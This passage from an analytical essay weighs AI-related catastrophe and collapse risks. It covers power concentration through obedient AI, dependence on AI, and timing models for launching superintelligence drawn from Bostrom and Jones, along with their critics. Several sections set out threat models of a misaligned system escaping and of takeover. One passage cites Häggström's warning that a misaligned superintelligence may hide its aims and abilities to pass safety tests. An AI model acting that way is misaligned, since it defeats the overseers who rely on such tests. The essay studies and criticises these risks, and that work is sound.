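Jedlička's serious objection to both Kasirzadeh's scenario and that of Kulveit and colleagues is that they describe how each harm contributes to the next but leave out the people who would resist. Workers can strike, voters can elect governments that restrict AI, and customers can refuse to use it. People still decide whether to use what inventors make available, which Jedlička, borrowing an image from the historian Alex Roland, compares to choosing whether to walk through an open door.

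Events in 2026 partly support him. After the summer's incidents, the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic both called for slower development. But President Trump said the United States would not be "putting on brakes", because it was ahead of China. Kulveit and colleagues expect this kind of competitive pressure to defeat resistance. They also think AI could help governments prevent protests.

Their evidence for the whole process is still limited, because no country has yet replaced most of its workers with AI. Labour's share of American output has barely changed for over a century, through many waves of automation. The comparison with oil states isn't decisive either. Norway has earned a great deal from oil for decades and is still a democracy, perhaps because it had strong institutions before it found it.

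Resistance could also be dangerous. Jedlička warns that the expectation of very advanced AI could cause severe social conflict before anyone builds it. People might then keep their influence over AI but badly damage their institutions in the process.

### Power in a few hands

An AI system that always obeyed could be dangerous too, because it would obey whoever controlled it. Throughout history, rulers have needed many people to carry out their orders, and some have refused. Suppose an illegal seizure of power requires 20 officers, each with a 10% chance of refusing and raising the alarm. If they decide independently, the chance that all 20 obey is only about 12%. If obedient AI replaces 18 of them, the chance that the other two both obey is 81%.

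A dangerous concentration of power could develop as follows:

1. Only a few companies or governments can afford to build the most powerful AI.
2. Other people come to depend on it for their work, security and information.
3. The people who control it replace the soldiers, officials and employees who could have refused their orders.
4. They use their advantage to weaken the courts, elections and competitors that might remove them.

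Considerable evidence supports the first step. Jedlička writes that seven giant American companies and a handful of others control leading AI research, with support from investors and government agencies, while China's government also spends heavily on AI. Amodei's plan for a coalition of democracies with military superiority would deliberately concentrate power further, in the hope that its members would use it well.

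The evidence for the later steps is much weaker. Companies compete with each other, and governments can still regulate them. Sienicki and Sienicki stress that concentration alone is not a catastrophe. Anyone predicting one must explain how the powerful would cause harm and why nobody could stop them. They add that spreading powerful AI widely has its own risks, because the AI could become harder to monitor.

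Bendell is more worried about concentration than about AI as such. In *Breaking Together* he left AI out, because he wanted to concentrate on evidence of what was already happening. In a later essay, Bendell (2025), in *After the Alarm*, sorts the risks into five groups:

- environmental, such as the demand for energy and water
- consumer, such as misinformation and loss of privacy
- societal, such as manipulated elections, sabotage and autonomous weapons
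- existential, such as a superintelligence whose aims conflict with human values
- governance, meaning the efforts of AI companies to avoid liability and shape the laws that apply to them

He doesn't want people to reject AI. He has used it to plan journeys and to compare operations for his kitten's injured knee, and he offers readers a chatbot based on his book. He wants governments to hold AI companies responsible for harm their products cause, and he prefers the European Union's approach to the weaker liability that he says American companies are seeking. He also recommends avoiding the large American companies where possible. Organisations could instead run DeepSeek, an openly available Chinese model, on servers they control. He is wary of claims that AI is conscious, partly because such claims could help companies blame the software for harm.

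This position is consistent with his acceptance of collapse, since he expects many technologies to remain in use for some time. Strict liability is also a sensible response to companies that profit from putting others at risk. Switching to an openly available model, however, would do less than he hopes. It would protect a charity from sudden price rises and some surveillance, but it would hardly weaken companies with billions of dollars to invest. Criminals can also run open models on their own servers, where nobody can withdraw their access.

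### Support that fails when people need it

A society could come to rely on safe, well-governed AI and still suffer if something else cut it off. Baum, Maher and Haqq-Misra worked out a scenario of this kind for another technology. Baum, Maher and Haqq-Misra (2013), in *Double Catastrophe*, consider stratospheric aerosol injection, a form of geoengineering in which people spray tiny particles high into the atmosphere to reflect sunlight and cool the Earth. It might cost as little as several billion dollars a year. Their scenario has four stages:

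1. Governments use the particles to hold temperatures steady, but greenhouse gases go on building up in the air.
2. A pandemic, nuclear war or other disaster destroys the world's ability to continue spraying.
3. The particles fall out of the air within about five years, and temperatures rise by around 2°C per decade, ten times as fast as they were rising when the paper appeared.
4. The survivors, who are already short of fuel and fertiliser, no longer know which crops will grow from one year to the next.

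Baum and colleagues can't rule out that this would end technological civilisation permanently or even cause human extinction. The longer emissions continued while the particles blocked some sunlight, the worse the sudden warming would be.

They conclude that the decision to use the particles depends on whether a double catastrophe is more likely than climate change without them to destroy civilisation permanently. In a simplified version, let *w* be the chance that climate change alone permanently destroys civilisation, and *c* the chance that some other disaster causes a global collapse. Let *s* be the chance that this collapse is permanent without the particles, and *d* the chance that it is permanent with them. Using the particles reduces the total risk only if *w* is greater than *c*(*d* − *s*). For example, if *c* is 10%, *s* is 5% and *d* is 25%, using them reduces the risk only if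 *w* is above 2%.

The scenario needs a very large disaster. Baum and colleagues think that neither the Second World War nor the First World War combined with the 1918 flu would have been enough to stop a broad international programme, because some industrial countries kept their technical capacity. They acknowledge that the cooler climate might also have left society stronger before the disaster, which could help it survive. Researchers still disagree about how serious and manageable the sudden warming would be, as *Economic assessment of SRM under sociopolitical and geophysical tipping dynamics* notes. (SRM is solar radiation management, the general name for reflecting sunlight to cool the Earth.)

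AI could create a similar trap. Suppose a country uses it to run the power grid, plan food deliveries and diagnose patients. These services work better than before, so the country stops training people to do this work without AI. If 5% of the people who still have these skills retire each year, about 36% will be left after 20 years. If a war then cuts the supply of electricity and chips, the AI will fail just when people need to repair the grid and ration food.

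The country may still have been right to use AI if doing so made the war or the collapse less likely. Suppose a collapse would kill 4 billion people in a society that could manage without AI, and 6 billion in one that couldn't. Reliance on AI would save lives on average only if it reduced the chance of collapse by more than a third. Reducing the chance from 10% to 6% would lower expected deaths from 400 million to 360 million, but reducing it only to 7% would raise them to 420 million.

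The comparison with geoengineering has limits. When the spraying stops, the greenhouse gases that have built up in the air cause rapid warming whatever people do. No similar hazard builds up while AI is in use, so the damage from losing it depends on what people can still do for themselves. A country can keep manual controls and paper records, and a small AI model on a laptop with a solar panel might even help survivors. But governments can easily neglect these precautions while everything works, just as they can neglect spare capacity in a power grid.

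Dependence also makes a dangerous system harder to switch off. Sienicki and Sienicki explain that an organisation may have the legal right and the physical means to shut a system down, but no other way to provide the service. Suppose a hospital network discovers a fault in its AI that might kill 10 patients a month. If switching it off would kill 100 in the first month, the managers will probably leave it on while they look for a repair. If they had kept trained staff who could take over, they could switch it off the same day.

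### Which harms could be undone

Whether people can undo the harm matters as much as how it begins. Sienicki and Sienicki separate recoverable disruption from three permanent outcomes, which are close to Ord's: extinction, unrecoverable collapse and a permanent loss of human influence over the future. Each of the dangers could end either way:

| Danger | People could recover if | The loss would be permanent if |
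|---|---|---|
| A misaligned system escapes | They can stop it and repair the damage | It kills everyone or keeps control forever |
| AI replaces people in work and government | They can still change the rules or take back important tasks | They have no realistic way to regain influence |
| A few people seize power with AI | Soldiers, courts or rivals can remove them | Automated forces defeat every attempt to remove them |
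| Society collapses after losing AI it relied on | Survivors can feed themselves and relearn old skills | Survivors die out or can never rebuild |

A claim about the last column needs much more evidence than a claim that AI could do serious damage, because even a century without recovery would not prove that recovery was impossible.

Sienicki and Sienicki also show why it would be a mistake to look only at sudden disasters. Let *c* be the chance that AI causes a worldwide catastrophe, *q* the chance that humanity then avoids all three permanent outcomes, and *g* the chance that one of those outcomes occurs without such a catastrophe. The total chance of a permanent outcome is

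*c*(1 − *q*) + *g*.

They give no estimates for these quantities, but suppose *c* is 10%, *q* is 95% and *g* is 2%. The total is then 2.5%, of which catastrophes contribute only 0.5 percentage points. Halving the chance of a catastrophe would reduce the total to 2.25%, while halving the chance of a gradual permanent loss would reduce it to 1.5%. With other figures, sudden catastrophes would matter more.

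The incidents at OpenAI in 2026 were recoverable. The company discovered them, warned the affected agencies and was able to stop training. A government would find it much harder to stop using a faulty system if its tax offices, hospitals and army all depended on it.

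## Weighing the risk of waiting against the risk of AI

Superintelligence could protect people from a collapse or destroy them, and the odds may depend on when they build it. If safety research makes it less dangerous each year, people have a reason to wait. But the longer they wait, the more likely it is that a war or pandemic causes a collapse first.

### A simple timing model

Three numbers describe the choice:

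- *h*, the background risk: the yearly chance of a permanent collapse while people wait
- *p*, the transition risk: the chance that superintelligence causes a permanent catastrophe when people launch it
- *s*, the yearly rate at which safety research reduces *p*

Suppose for now that a successful launch ends the background risk for good. Humanity then has to avoid a permanent collapse for *t* years and survive the launch. The chance of doing both is

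e^(−*ht*)(1 − *p*(*t*)), where *p*(*t*) = *p*₀e^(−*st*)

and *p*₀ is the risk of launching today. Another year of waiting lowers the transition risk by about *s* × *p*. It costs about *h* × (1 − *p*), the chance that a collapse prevents a launch that would have succeeded. The gain shrinks as *p* falls, and it equals the cost when

*p* = *h*/(*h* + *s*).

It is best to wait until *p* falls to that level and then launch.

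The numbers in this illustration are invented. A launch today would carry a 20% risk, research reduces that risk by a tenth each year, and the chance of a collapse is 1% a year. If every collapse is permanent, people should wait until the AI risk has fallen to 0.01/0.11, or about 9%, which takes about 8 years. If only one collapse in ten is permanent, the annual chance of a permanent collapse, *h*, is 0.1%, and people should wait until the AI risk is about 1%, which takes about 30 years.

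| Years of waiting | AI risk at launch | Chance of coming through if every collapse is permanent | Chance if one in ten is permanent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 80% | 80% |
| 8 | 9% | 84% | 90% |
| 20 | 3% | 80% | 95% |
| 30 | 1% | 73% | 96% |
| 60 | 0.05% | 55% | 94% |

The chance of recovery therefore matters even to people who would never accept a collapse. Someone who expects survivors to rebuild can be much more patient about AI. Someone who gives the last two columns equal weight should wait about 14 years, which gives an 88% chance of survival.

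The last column counts a collapse as no loss if people recover from it. That is wrong if billions die, and the survivors' descendants would still face the risk from AI. Including those losses would shorten the best waiting time.

How long to wait also depends on whose disaster people are trying to avoid. A government that fears losing a war might put the yearly risk at 3%, because it counts its own defeat as a disaster. By the same formula, it would launch at any AI risk below 23%. Since the risk today is 20%, it would launch now, exposing everyone else to that risk of catastrophe to protect itself.

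### Changing the assumptions

Nobody knows the true values of these numbers, so it is worth changing them one at a time.

| Assumptions | Launch once the AI risk is down to | Best wait |
|---|---|---|
| As above, with every collapse permanent | 9% | 8 years |
| Research reduces the AI risk by only 1% a year | 50% | None |
| Research does not reduce the AI risk | Anything below 100% | None |
| Success only halves the background risk | 5% | 14 years |
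| Success leaves the background risk as it was | 0% | Forever |

With these figures, waiting is worthwhile only if research reduces the AI risk by more than 4% a year.

In the third row, it is best to launch at once even if the risk of catastrophe is 99%. This result looks absurd, and it follows from the model's assumption that the background risk never falls without superintelligence. At 1% a year, humanity has only a 37% chance of lasting a century and almost no chance of lasting a thousand years, so nearly any gamble is better. But people may be able to reduce the background risk by other means. If the risk is 10% this century and halves in every later one, as in the earlier example, the chance of never suffering a permanent collapse is about 81%. That is slightly better than the 80% from launching today, so if research could not make AI safer, it would be best never to launch.

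The last two rows use different assumptions about what a successful launch achieves. If it lowers the background risk without eliminating it, the *h* in the formula becomes the amount by which superintelligence reduces that risk. A system that cured diseases but left governments as likely to fight as before might reduce the risk of collapse very little, in which case people should insist that the AI be much safer before they launch it.

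*How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) makes a similar comparison using estimates instead of invented numbers. Its author guesses that a superintelligence launched in 2022 would have had a 50% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and that each year of research would lower this by about one percentage point. The author takes the background risk from Ord's per-century estimates, which include 1 in 10,000 for all natural causes combined. With these figures, a year's delay removes about 300 times as much risk as it adds.

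The guess of one percentage point a year has little support, but delay would still be better even if the guess is far too high. The comparison has a greater weakness, which is that it leaves out engineered diseases, nanotechnology and autonomous weapons, the risks the author considers the best reason for speed. In the timing model, Ord's figures for nuclear war, climate change and natural disasters alone give a best wait of about 65 years. If new weapons and engineered diseases added a 3% risk per century, the best wait would fall to about 40 years.

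Delay could also make AI more dangerous. Faster computers would accumulate during the delay, so AI might improve suddenly once development resumed.

### Bostrom's calculation

Bostrom asks how long people alive today can expect to live, rather than whether humanity will survive. He estimates that they have 40 years left on average, because global life expectancy is about 73 and the median age is a little over 30. A superintelligence that cured ageing might keep everyone's annual risk of death at the level of healthy 20-year-olds in rich countries, about 0.07%. At that rate, people would live another 1,400 years on average.

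If *x* is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching now gives people longer lives on average than never launching if

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any *x* below about 97%.

His general formula also allows for the quality of life. If *m*₀ and *m*₁ are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch, and *q*₀ and *q*₁ are the quality of a year of life before and after, the launch is worthwhile if

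*x* < 1 − (*q*₀*m*₁)/(*q*₁*m*₀).

For example, if people would live 60 more years instead of 40, and each year would be as good as now, the limit is 1 − 40/60, or 33%.

| Life after a successful launch | Highest acceptable risk if life is as good as now | If life is twice as good |
|---|---|---|
| 1,400 years | 97% | 99% |
| 1,400 years, discounted at 3% a year | 44% | 72% |
| 60 years | 33% | 67% |

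The middle row uses what Bostrom calls a medium discount rate. At that rate, a year of life a century from now counts about 5% as much as a year today, so most of the 1,400 years count for almost nothing. The 97% figure therefore depends on valuing a year of life in the year 3000 as much as one next year.

These limits compare launching now with never launching. When people can wait, Bostrom's formula is very close to the timing model for collapse. They should launch when the AI risk falls to

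(*m*₀ − *m*₁)/(*m*₀ + *s*).

The death rate of individuals has taken the place of the risk of collapse. If a launch today would carry a 50% risk, the formula gives these results:

| Yearly rate of safety progress (*s*) | Launch once the AI risk is down to | Best wait |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | None |
| 5% | 32% | 9 years |
| 10% | 19% | 9 years |
| 50% | 5% | 5 years |

Waiting is less worthwhile when safety research progresses very slowly, because waiting adds little safety, or very fast, because the work is soon done. Long waits are best only when AI starts out very dangerous and safety improves at a moderate rate. If catastrophe is almost certain and research makes no progress, it is best never to launch AI.

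Bostrom then finds that discounting the future usually favours waiting, because the very long life people might gain counts for less, while an early death counts almost in full. With a 20% risk today and safety progress of 10% a year, a 3% discount rate lengthens the best wait from about three and a half months to nearly two and a half years. If life after the launch would also be twice as good, it is best to launch immediately, because people who discount the future lose more by putting off the better life.

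He also allows for caution about risk. Few people would toss a coin for a doubled lifespan or immediate death, even though the average result is no worse than refusing. This caution lengthens the waits, but usually not by much.

### When to pause

Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest just after people have built a system capable of becoming a superintelligence, but before they use it widely. Researchers can then study the system itself and use it to help with the research, instead of studying weaker systems and guessing which results will still hold. He imagines weeks or months of very rapid progress, about a year of fairly rapid progress, and then a slowdown as the easier problems run out. In many of his scenarios, the best policy, which he summarizes as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", is to reach this stage quickly and then pause for a few months to a few years.

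*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) examines the same choice with another model. Safety research is more productive when AI is stronger, and later findings have less time to become outdated, but earlier findings can protect people during more of AI's development. If any pause of a given length would help, there is a best time to start it, which need not be the last possible moment. In one scenario, a developer with a 12-month lead uses all of it to pause and moves computing power to safety research, so that safety knowledge grows 2.16 times as fast as usual. Safety research can also make AI more capable, a serious complication that the model leaves out.

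A late pause also lets people test the system. In Bostrom's model, a system with a 10% risk of causing catastrophe passes each test 90% of the time, and one with a 90% risk passes 10% of the time. If the two are equally likely at first, a single pass raises the probability that the system is the safer one to 90%. But if the choice is between a 10% risk and a 20% risk, a pass raises it only from 50% to 53%. Such tests can identify very dangerous systems but do little to distinguish a fairly safe system from one that is twice as dangerous.

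Even that is too optimistic if the system can recognise a test. In his criticism of Amodei, Häggström warns that a misaligned superintelligence may hide both its aims and its abilities. If dangerous systems passed as often as safe ones, a pass would be no evidence of safety, and the value of the pause would depend on other kinds of research.

The case for a pause also depends on who pauses. Bostrom looks most favourably on a leading company using its lead to pause, because this needs no new authority and ends when a competitor catches up. But he thinks any such lead is now only a few months. A national moratorium could last longer, but it might exempt the armed forces and shift AI research into secret military projects. A strictly enforced international ban could avoid that, but it might never end or might require a dangerously powerful authority to enforce it. For these reasons, he says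 his calculations do not by themselves support any particular policy.

### Why ageing decides the answer

Bostrom mentions war and biological weapons, but the threat of collapse has almost no effect on the 97% risk he calculates as acceptable. If there were also a 1% chance each year of a collapse that killed everyone, people could expect to live about 29 more years without superintelligence instead of 40, and the acceptable risk would rise to 98%.

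Now suppose superintelligence prevented collapse but did nothing about ageing. If there is a one in a thousand chance each year of a collapse that kills half of humanity, each person's yearly risk of dying in one is 0.05%. Removing that risk would raise average remaining life from 39.2 years to 40, so the acceptable risk from AI would be only about 2%.

The difference is just as large when people can wait. Suppose the AI risk is 20% today and safety progress is 10% a year. To protect humanity from a permanent collapse, it is best to wait 8 or 30 years, depending on how often survivors recover. To maximise the lifespans of people alive today, it is best to wait about three and a half months and launch AI when the risk is 19%. Bostrom's result is therefore about curing old age and is not a reason to build AI to prevent collapse.

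People of different ages should also prefer different launch dates. By the same formula, someone with 60 years left should want to wait almost 4 years, while someone with 5 years left should accept an immediate launch at any risk up to 66%. Bostrom thinks that extra concern for the worst-off favours speed, because the old, the sick and the poor generally have less to lose. If a life is complete at about 70, however, it favours waiting, because an early launch could deprive the young of a full life while the old had little to gain. He reasonably rejects that view, because people dislike old age mainly for the illness and loneliness that often come with it.

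### Wealth as a reason to take the risk

A more common hope is that AI will make people rich. In *The AI Dilemma*, Jones (2024) considers AI that speeds up economic growth but might cause human extinction. Stanford's business school describes a simple version in which incomes grow by 10% a year and the chance of extinction is 1% a year. After 40 years, people would be about 45 times as rich, but they would have run a 33% risk of extinction.

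Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much people who are already rich benefit from more money. If every doubling of income adds the same amount of well-being, which economists call logarithmic utility, Jones finds that it can be worth accepting a one in three chance of extinction. But each doubling probably adds less than the one before. If each adds half as much, even unlimited wealth adds only twice as much well-being as the first doubling. In a set of slides, Jones (2025) puts the highest acceptable risk at 2% or less if the benefit shrinks at least this quickly, because people would then rather live longer than consume more.

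Longer lives change the result again. If AI would halve death rates, Jones finds that even very cautious people should accept a risk of about 25%, because what matters to each person is the total risk of dying, whether from cancer or from AI. Bostrom's basic formula would allow up to 50% in this case. In both calculations, the medical benefits justify taking a large risk.

The same concern for living people justifies spending a great deal on safety. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) starts from what Americans are willing to pay to avoid other dangers. This implies that avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth about $100,000 per person, more than average annual output per person. Spread over 20 years, that comes to about 5% of national output a year. How much governments should spend depends on how much the spending reduces the risk, but in most of the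 cases Jones considers, spending at least 1% of national output a year is justified even if future generations are given no weight.

The timing model supports his view. In the illustration where every collapse is permanent, launching at the best date instead of today raises the chance of avoiding catastrophe from 80% to 84%. If more money doubled the rate of safety progress to 20% a year, the chance would rise to almost 89%, and the best wait would be slightly shorter. More money might not speed up progress that much, but people who disagree about when to launch could still agree to spend more on safety.

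Models like these are also easy to get wrong. *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk'* (Houlden, 2024) extends Jones's work to include pauses. Houlden later found an error in the code and reported that, in some cases, pausing was better than not pausing after all.

### The interests of future people

Even a modest concern for people not yet born changes Bostrom's results. Suppose launching AI today would carry a 50% risk of extinction, and safety progress cuts that risk by 5% a year. People who care only about their own lifespans should wait about 9 years and accept a 32% risk. If they would give up a tenth of their expected lifespan for the sake of future generations, they could wait about 22 years and reduce the risk to 17%.

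Bostrom left the impersonal view to future work and doesn't claim that the person-affecting view is correct. He has told critics that it may be one part of a better view, and that philosophers often work out what follows from a single principle. He also points out that voters and governments pay far more attention to living citizens than to people who might exist thousands of years from now. That is true, but people can care less about future generations without being indifferent to extinction; many parents, for example, want their grandchildren to have children too.

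The philosopher David Thorstad questions the other extreme, that reducing the risk of extinction is overwhelmingly important because the future could be so large. Harris summarises the argument of his paper *High risk, low reward*. Suppose that each century humanity survives is worth one unit, and that the risk of extinction is *r* in every century. The expected value of the future is then

(1 − *r*)/*r*.

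If *r* is 20%, the future is worth 4 units, and halving the risk for this century only raises its value to 4.5. If *r* is 2%, the future is worth 49 units, and the same reduction raises its value to 49.5. The gain is half a century's worth of value in both cases. When the risk is high, people who survive this century will probably not survive many more, so saving them secures only a short future.

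The conclusion changes if humanity is in a time of perils. Suppose the risk is 20% this century but only 0.1% in each later century. People who survive this century can then expect a future worth 1,000 units, and halving the present risk is worth 100 units instead of half a unit. Thorstad therefore asks why anyone should expect the risk to fall so far. He considers three reasons and finds them weak:

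- People may become wiser, but nobody has explained precisely why their wisdom should catch up with their power.
- Richer societies may spend more on safety, but technology could create dangers faster than money removes them.
- People may settle other planets, but that would give little protection from misaligned AI or engineered diseases.

Readers of Harris's summary object that this list omits the reason many longtermists find most convincing, which is that a well-aligned superintelligence would end the time of perils. Thorstad mentions this kind of AI only in a footnote. The omission matters, but his critics still need evidence that superintelligence would keep the risk extremely low for thousands of years. The timing model assumes this, since a successful launch ends the background risk in the model.

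If Thorstad is right, the argument for accepting a collapse to gain a trillion future lives is much weaker, and so is the argument for gambling on AI to secure them. Extinction would still kill about 8 billion people, which is reason enough to prevent it.

### Death for 97% and long life for 3%

Another objection to Bostrom's calculation starts from a footnote in which he explains that the risk in his formula can also stand for the share of people expected to die at the launch. A machine that was certain to kill 97% of people and give the other 3% another 1,400 years each would raise average remaining life from 40 years to 42. It would therefore pass Bostrom's first test, even though almost everyone would call using it mass murder.

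In one respect, a 97% chance of killing everyone is even worse. The machine would leave about 240 million survivors, who could have children and rebuild, whereas extinction would leave nobody to do so.

Bostrom replies that his first model shows only when launching increases life expectancy, not when it is acceptable. His later models allow for caution and unequal lifespans. He adds that killing people chosen by lottery may be morally different from allowing technology to advance, and that a world in which a few live for centuries while the rest die is very unequal.

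His first reply is fair, but caution alone changes the result less than one might expect. People who valued extra years as cautiously as Bostrom assumes in his medium case would still accept about a 93% risk of death for a chance at 1,400 years instead of a certain 40. The distinction between killing and allowing death is more useful for governments than for AI companies. A government that fails to stop a launch allows it, but a company that launches a system it expects to kill people is much closer to using the machine.

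The formula also can't represent an outcome worse than death, because it gives life after a successful launch a positive value. If a few people used obedient AI to dominate everyone else forever, living for 1,400 years might mean suffering for longer.

Häggström is angrier about how people may use the paper. He accuses Bostrom of preparing a motte-and-bailey defence, in which someone advances a bold claim but retreats to a modest one when challenged. The bold claim is that humanity should hurry, and the modest one is that it should hurry if only people alive today mattered. Häggström holds Bostrom responsible for publishing this part of the analysis first, when companies are already racing to develop AI.

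Häggström also doubts that the formula describes what living people want. If someone offered ordinary people a thousand years of life in return for accepting a 95%, 20% or even 1% chance that AI would kill everyone in 2030, he expects most would think that person was on drugs. People could be mistaken about their own interests, but he does not think that entitles anyone to take such a risk on their behalf.

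I would not expect a careful reader to miss the paper's restrictions, since its subtitle refers to "existing people".

But politicians and executives often hear only a paper's most striking number, and people will repeat the 97% figure without its conditions.

### "Now or never"

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that building superintelligence soon is not the only way to help people who are dying. They point to gene therapy, cancer vaccines and AI tools built for medical research, none of which requires superintelligence. They also suggest preserving the brains of people who die, in the hope that later medicine could revive them. They say that, as far as they know, nobody has asked the sick whether they want to put their families in danger for the chance of a cure.

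Bostrom's first calculation compares only launching now with never launching, but most of his paper is about how long to wait. His disagreement with Yudkowsky and Soares is mainly about the odds. If a launch were almost certain to kill everyone, as they believe, and safety research made no progress, Bostrom's formula would also favour never launching. But if the risk today is 99% and research reduces it by 10% a year, the best wait under his formula is about 16 years, after which people would launch at a risk of 19%. Yudkowsky and Soares would surely refuse to launch at that risk too, because they don't think living people's chance of a longer life justifies risking everyone.

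Waiting would do much less harm if brain preservation worked. Suppose the AI risk is 20% today and safety progress is 10% a year. If everyone who died before a successful launch had an even chance of being revived afterwards, the best wait would rise from three and a half months to about 7 years. But nobody has revived a preserved human brain, and hardly anyone signs up for the procedure, so it offers little to most people who will die in the next few years.

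Progress against ageing would help far more people, and Bostrom largely agrees with his opponents on this point. He imagines that people become confident that medicine will cut the rate of age-related decline by 90% within five years, without superintelligence. It might then make sense to wait 50 years for safer AI, because people would be less likely to die in those 50 years than they now are in 10. He thinks such a breakthrough is more likely if superintelligence is still several decades away. Yudkowsky and Soares want people to work towards the breakthrough now.

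## Ways to prevent collapse without depending on superintelligence

People can reduce the risk of collapse without superintelligence. The main proposals are to prepare backup food supplies and stores of knowledge, use fewer resources, reform institutions, develop protective technologies before dangerous ones, and slow down AI. In the timing model, a lower background risk also makes it worthwhile to wait longer for safer AI.

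### Food without sunlight or industry

A nuclear war, supervolcano or asteroid could fill the upper atmosphere with soot or dust and ruin harvests for years. Blanco and colleagues cite research in which the climate effects of nuclear war alone cause a famine affecting over 5 billion people.

Storing enough food for this would be very expensive. At 2,100 kilocalories a day, a person needs about 225 kilograms of grain a year, so 8 billion people need 1.8 billion tons. At $250 a ton, the grain for a one-year reserve would cost $450 billion, and for a five-year reserve over $2 trillion, not including storage. The world grows only about 3 billion tons of grain a year, so buying that much quickly would also raise prices for people who are hungry now.

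The Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters (ALLFED), a research group that the engineer David Denkenberger helped found, looks instead for foods that people could start producing after the disaster:

- cold-tolerant crops, such as potatoes, planted in the tropics
- seaweed grown on ropes in the sea
- sugar made from wood and straw in converted paper mills
- protein from bacteria that feed on natural gas or hydrogen

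In a 2024 simulation, ALLFED's Florian Jehn and colleagues found that after a nuclear war, seaweed farms could expand within 9 to 14 months to produce the equivalent of 45% of the world's human food demand, or enough calories for 3.6 billion people. They would feed fewer people than that because much of the seaweed would become animal feed or fuel. People would also have to survive until the farms were ready. The world's grain stocks are around 900 million tons, which would feed everyone for about six months if countries shared them perfectly.

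Losing electricity would be a different problem, because paper mills and protein factories need power. ALLFED researchers estimate that yields of the main crops would fall by a third to a half once farmers ran out of fertiliser, pesticides and fuel. Farmers would then need hand tools, draught animals and more beans and clover.

Preparing for these disasters could be good value even if they are unlikely. Suppose research, pilot factories and emergency plans cost $1 billion, and there is a 1% chance of a disaster that would otherwise starve 4 billion people. If the preparations saved one in twenty of those people, they would save 2 million lives on average, at $500 each. If the chance were only 0.1%, the cost would be $5,000 per life, about what the best malaria charities spend. However, the one-in-twenty figure is a guess. Nobody has tried to expand production of these foods at nearly the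 necessary speed, and governments might seize ships and ban exports just when others needed the food.

### Knowledge and local backups

Blanco and colleagues recommend storing what survivors would need to rebuild. The Svalbard Global Seed Vault in the Norwegian Arctic already holds over a million seed samples. But survivors would have to find such a store and understand what was in it. Blanco and colleagues compare this to the problem of warning people thousands of years from now about buried nuclear waste. Manuals can't replace practice, so a good recovery plan also needs apprenticeships.

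Local backups can keep a failure from becoming a collapse. If a hospital's main supply fails on 1% of days and its own solar panels and batteries fail on 10% of days, it will be without power on only 0.1% of days, assuming the two fail independently. A nuclear winter could reduce the panels' output and shut down the grid at the same time, so a hospital preparing for that would need a different backup.

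Recovery planning is less powerful than the simulation by Blanco and colleagues makes it look. In their Ouroboros scenario, the number of collapses falls from three to one when people regain 60% of resources after a collapse instead of 15%. But the simulation stops after 1,000 years, and under its equations the second collapse would come in about year 1,055. Better recovery leaves the underlying problem in place but gives people several more centuries to solve it.

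### Using less

Degrowth authors, such as the anthropologist Jason Hickel, propose that rich countries reduce depletion and pollution at the source through planned cuts in energy and material use, while protecting people's welfare. Their governments would shrink wasteful industries, shorten the working week and provide more public services, while poor countries could continue to grow.

Using less postpones depletion, as it did in the simulation. Blanco and colleagues point out that recycling, renewable energy and greater efficiency would also reduce depletion, and none of these requires a smaller economy. Britain has roughly halved the greenhouse gas emissions within its borders since 1990 while its economy has grown, although some of those emissions moved abroad with its factories. Degrowth authors reply that such cuts are too slow and that few countries have reduced their use of materials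 in the same way.

Restraint by rich countries may not be enough either. Suppose 1 billion people in rich countries each use 25 tons of materials a year, and the other 7 billion each use 10 tons, which makes 95 billion tons in total. If the rich cut their use by 40% and everyone else's rose to a modest 12 tons, the total would rise to 99 billion tons.

Poor people could also lose income when rich people buy fewer of their exports. In 2020 the pandemic shrank the world economy by about 3%. Carbon dioxide emissions fell by about 5%, but tens of millions of people fell into extreme poverty. This was an unplanned recession, not the fairer reduction that degrowth advocates want, but no democracy has yet voted for a planned reduction. A government that carried one out would find it hard to pay for the promised services. If a country's debt equals its annual output, and output shrinks by 2% a year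 for ten years, the debt will equal 122% of output even if the government borrows nothing more.

Taxing pollution and cutting waste seem much more achievable than shrinking whole economies, and they would do some of the same work.

### Citizens' juries and a limit on wealth

Kemp aims his remedies at domination by elites, which he thinks makes societies fragile. In the profile by Wismayer, he proposes citizens' juries whose randomly chosen members hear from non-partisan experts before they decide. He thinks competition for power favours psychopaths and narcissists. A lottery would select them only in proportion to their share of the population, so if that share were 5%, a jury of 100 would have five on average.

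A large group can also be wiser than its members. If 101 jurors each have a 60% chance of being right and decide independently, the majority will be right about 98% of the time. But if each has only a 45% chance, perhaps because experts misled them, the majority will be right only about 16% of the time. Real jurors hear the same experts and talk to each other, so their mistakes are not independent.

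Kemp thinks a jury of 100 random Americans would almost certainly have refused to test the first atomic bomb in July 1945, when some scientists saw a small chance that it would ignite the atmosphere. That is far from obvious, given that 85% of Americans in a Gallup poll that August approved of the atomic bombing of Japan. They knew by then that the atmosphere had not caught fire, but a jury in July might still have approved the test because American soldiers were dying in the war.

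Ireland provides better evidence. A citizens' assembly of 99 people recommended relaxing the country's strict abortion law, and 66% of voters agreed in a 2018 referendum. But Ireland could change that law alone, whereas a country that gives up nuclear weapons has to worry about what its rivals will do. Governments can also weaken or drop an assembly's proposals, as the French government did with many of the 149 climate proposals made by an assembly of 150 citizens in 2020.

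Kemp also wants companies and states to pay for the damage they cause, and wants to cap personal wealth at $10 million. Archaeological evidence offers some support for reducing inequality. At Çatalhöyük, an early town in what is now Turkey, people lived in similar houses for about a thousand years. Inequality then doubled within three centuries, and a few centuries later the town was empty. Teotihuacan, in Mexico, became more equal after a period of priestly rule and human sacrifice, but the old oligarchy later returned. A society can therefore become more equal without collapsing, but the change may not last.

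Charging polluters is a well-tested policy. The limit on wealth would be much harder to carry out. The owner of a $10 billion company would have to give up 99.9% of it, and if the government took the shares, politicians would gain the power that the owner lost. Kemp's programme also includes electing leaders who will scrap nuclear weapons and fossil fuels. The reviewer in The Irish Times finds the programme too vague to inspire confidence. That criticism is fair overall, but less so for citizens' assemblies, which several countries have already tried.

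### Protective technologies and limited AI

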